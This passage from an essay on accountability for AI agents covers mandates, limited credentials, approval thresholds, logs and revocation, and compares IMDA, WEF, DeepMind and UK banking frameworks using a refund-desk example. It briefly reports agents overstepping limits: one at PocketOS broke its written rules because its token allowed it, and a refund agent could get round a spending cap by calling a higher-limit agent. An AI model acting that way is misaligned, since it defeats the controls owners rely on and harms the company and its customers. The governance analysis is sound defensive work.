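| Owner | Head of customer service |
| New approval needed | Every three months, and whenever the vendor changes the model |

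A mandate limits what an agent may do but doesn't make it competent. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet of the World Economic Forum describes Mona, an AI agent that ran a café in Stockholm as an experiment and ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't suit its menu. Duet calls such failures governance failures, which seems only partly right. Any café manager needs authority to buy ingredients, and a mandate granting it would also have permitted this order, at least up to a spending limit.

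The agent should also have a *separate identity*, so that other systems can tell its actions from a person's. IMDA recommends that the company keep a central list of these identities and link each one to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A person is the best of these options, because a chain of supervising agents still has to end with a person, and a board can't question a department. The identity should also show the capacity in which the agent is acting, such as on its own account or for a particular clerk.

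*Limited credentials* enforce the mandate even if the agent disregards its instructions. IMDA recommends granting only the access a task needs, for a limited time, and never more than the person granting it has. It prefers fixed controls to written instructions, so a company should block an agent's calls to prohibited software rather than tell the agent not to make them. At PocketOS, the rules were in the agent's instructions, but the token still let the agent break them.

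The same logic applies when agents call on each other. The World Economic Forum's rule is that an agent works within both its own permissions and those of the agent that invoked it:

permissions in use = permissions of the caller ∩ permissions of the agent called.

If the refund agent has a $200 payment limit and calls a payment agent with a $5,000 limit, the payment agent can pay at most $200 on that job. Without this rule, the refund agent could get around its limit by calling an agent with a higher one.

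IMDA also includes a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt. A named person therefore renews the agent's mandate every month and sets the limits that the hardware enforces.

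*Approval thresholds* determine which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and blocking them if no approver is available. The threshold has to leave people enough time to check each proposal properly. If the refund agent makes 400 proposals a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would occupy more than eight clerks working eight-hour days. If only refunds above $200 need approval, and one proposal in ten exceeds that amount, the checks take 400 minutes, which one clerk can manage in a day.

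Dayos, another company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent settles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes solutions for an engineer's approval in another 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer checks a selection of the automatic decisions every two weeks. The scheme is sensible, but Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, even though someone may read a file before the company withdraws access to it.

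IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, to find out whether they are paying attention. The World Economic Forum suggests regularly testing approvers on cases with known answers, which is more informative because a low override rate is ambiguous.

Logs should record whose authority the agent used as well as what it did. An entry that reads "refund of $340, approved by clerk 12" would put the blame for the payment on the clerk. A much fairer entry would also record which mandate and credential the agent used, which records it had read and, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends, what the clerk could see when she approved the refund. She is less to blame if the screen hid the guest house's address, and the log would show whether it did.

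The last instrument is *revocation*. The owner must be able to cancel the agent's credentials as well as its written mandate, and somebody should test this before an emergency. But revocation only prevents future actions, and nobody could have revoked anything in nine seconds. For actions that fast, the company needs a delay or a way to undo them, such as the 48-hour window that Railway added.

### Four frameworks compared

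These instruments make it possible for someone to explain a decision. Frameworks differ more in whether anyone has to.

| Framework | Form | Who answers | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance | The organisation, which divides duties among its teams | Limits on access, and human approval for risky steps |
| World Economic Forum's ACAP | A record to complete for each deployment | A named deployment owner | Written authority that grows or shrinks with the evidence |
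| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | A research proposal from Google DeepMind | Whoever takes on the task, human or AI | Matching oversight to the task |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding law for financial firms | A named senior manager | Personal duties that regulators enforce |

IMDA's framework is the broadest, and its current version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It gives separate duties to senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and tells companies to set out each supplier's duties in their contracts. That advice could have helped PocketOS. Chan notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

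The ACAP is narrower but easier to use in an investigation, because it shows who authorised a particular agent to do a particular thing. It also fits the distinction between tools and delegated agents quite well. The World Economic Forum classes a fully scripted workflow as automation, so the refund script would not need a profile.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is the most ambitious of the four, since it also covers AI agents that delegate to each other or to people. It borrows the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, and asks how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. It also warns about the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain, every agent can forward a slightly wrong request because it falls within that zone. The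 paper recommends that agents stop and query such requests, and proposes stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. These are good ideas for organising work, but they are less help in deciding who answers to the board, because the paper lets accountability pass to an AI system, which can't bear the consequences.

The UK's senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and was later extended to most financial firms. It has no rules specific to AI agents, but it is the only one of the four with penalties. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against her personally, but they have to show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

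That test answers the complaint about control, because it depends on managers' precautions and not on the outcome. In 2018 a failed move to a new computer system locked many TSB customers out of their bank accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Although he had not written the software and couldn't have predicted each fault, the regulator penalised him because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. It would be natural to ask a manager who lets a vendor's AI agent handle customers' money what she checked before she switched it on.

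The regime could also encourage managers to collect paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps, whether or not those steps helped. Even an ACAP that nobody reads would serve as evidence. A forum can guard against this by asking the owner to demonstrate a control, for example by revoking the agent's credentials in front of the board.

### Who answers at the refund desk

The household-goods company can borrow the written statement and the test of reasonable steps from banking. The company itself answers to the customer in every version of the refund desk. Inside the company, the duties fall on whoever has real authority, meaning effective control over the choice, even if someone else's name is on the approval.

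| Question | Script | Recommender | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains a single refund? | The managers who set the limits | The clerk, if she could examine the case; otherwise the manager who organised her work | The agent's owner, from the log |
| Who explains why the system has this task? | The managers who adopted the rule | The head of customer service | The agent's owner, from the mandate |
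| What should the forum ask to see? | The rule and the order | The suggestion, what the clerk could see and how long she had | The mandate, the credentials used and the records the agent read |
| Who can correct the decision? | A manager with power to make exceptions | The clerk or her manager | The owner, or a clerk with power to reverse payments |
| Who may face consequences? | Managers for a bad rule; the programmer for coding it carelessly | The clerk for ignoring what she had the time and power to check; her manager for an impossible workload | The owner for a careless mandate or poor supervision; whoever granted needless access |
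| Who should not take the blame? | The clerk who tells the customer | A clerk who had no real chance to check | A clerk who only passes on the agent's decision |
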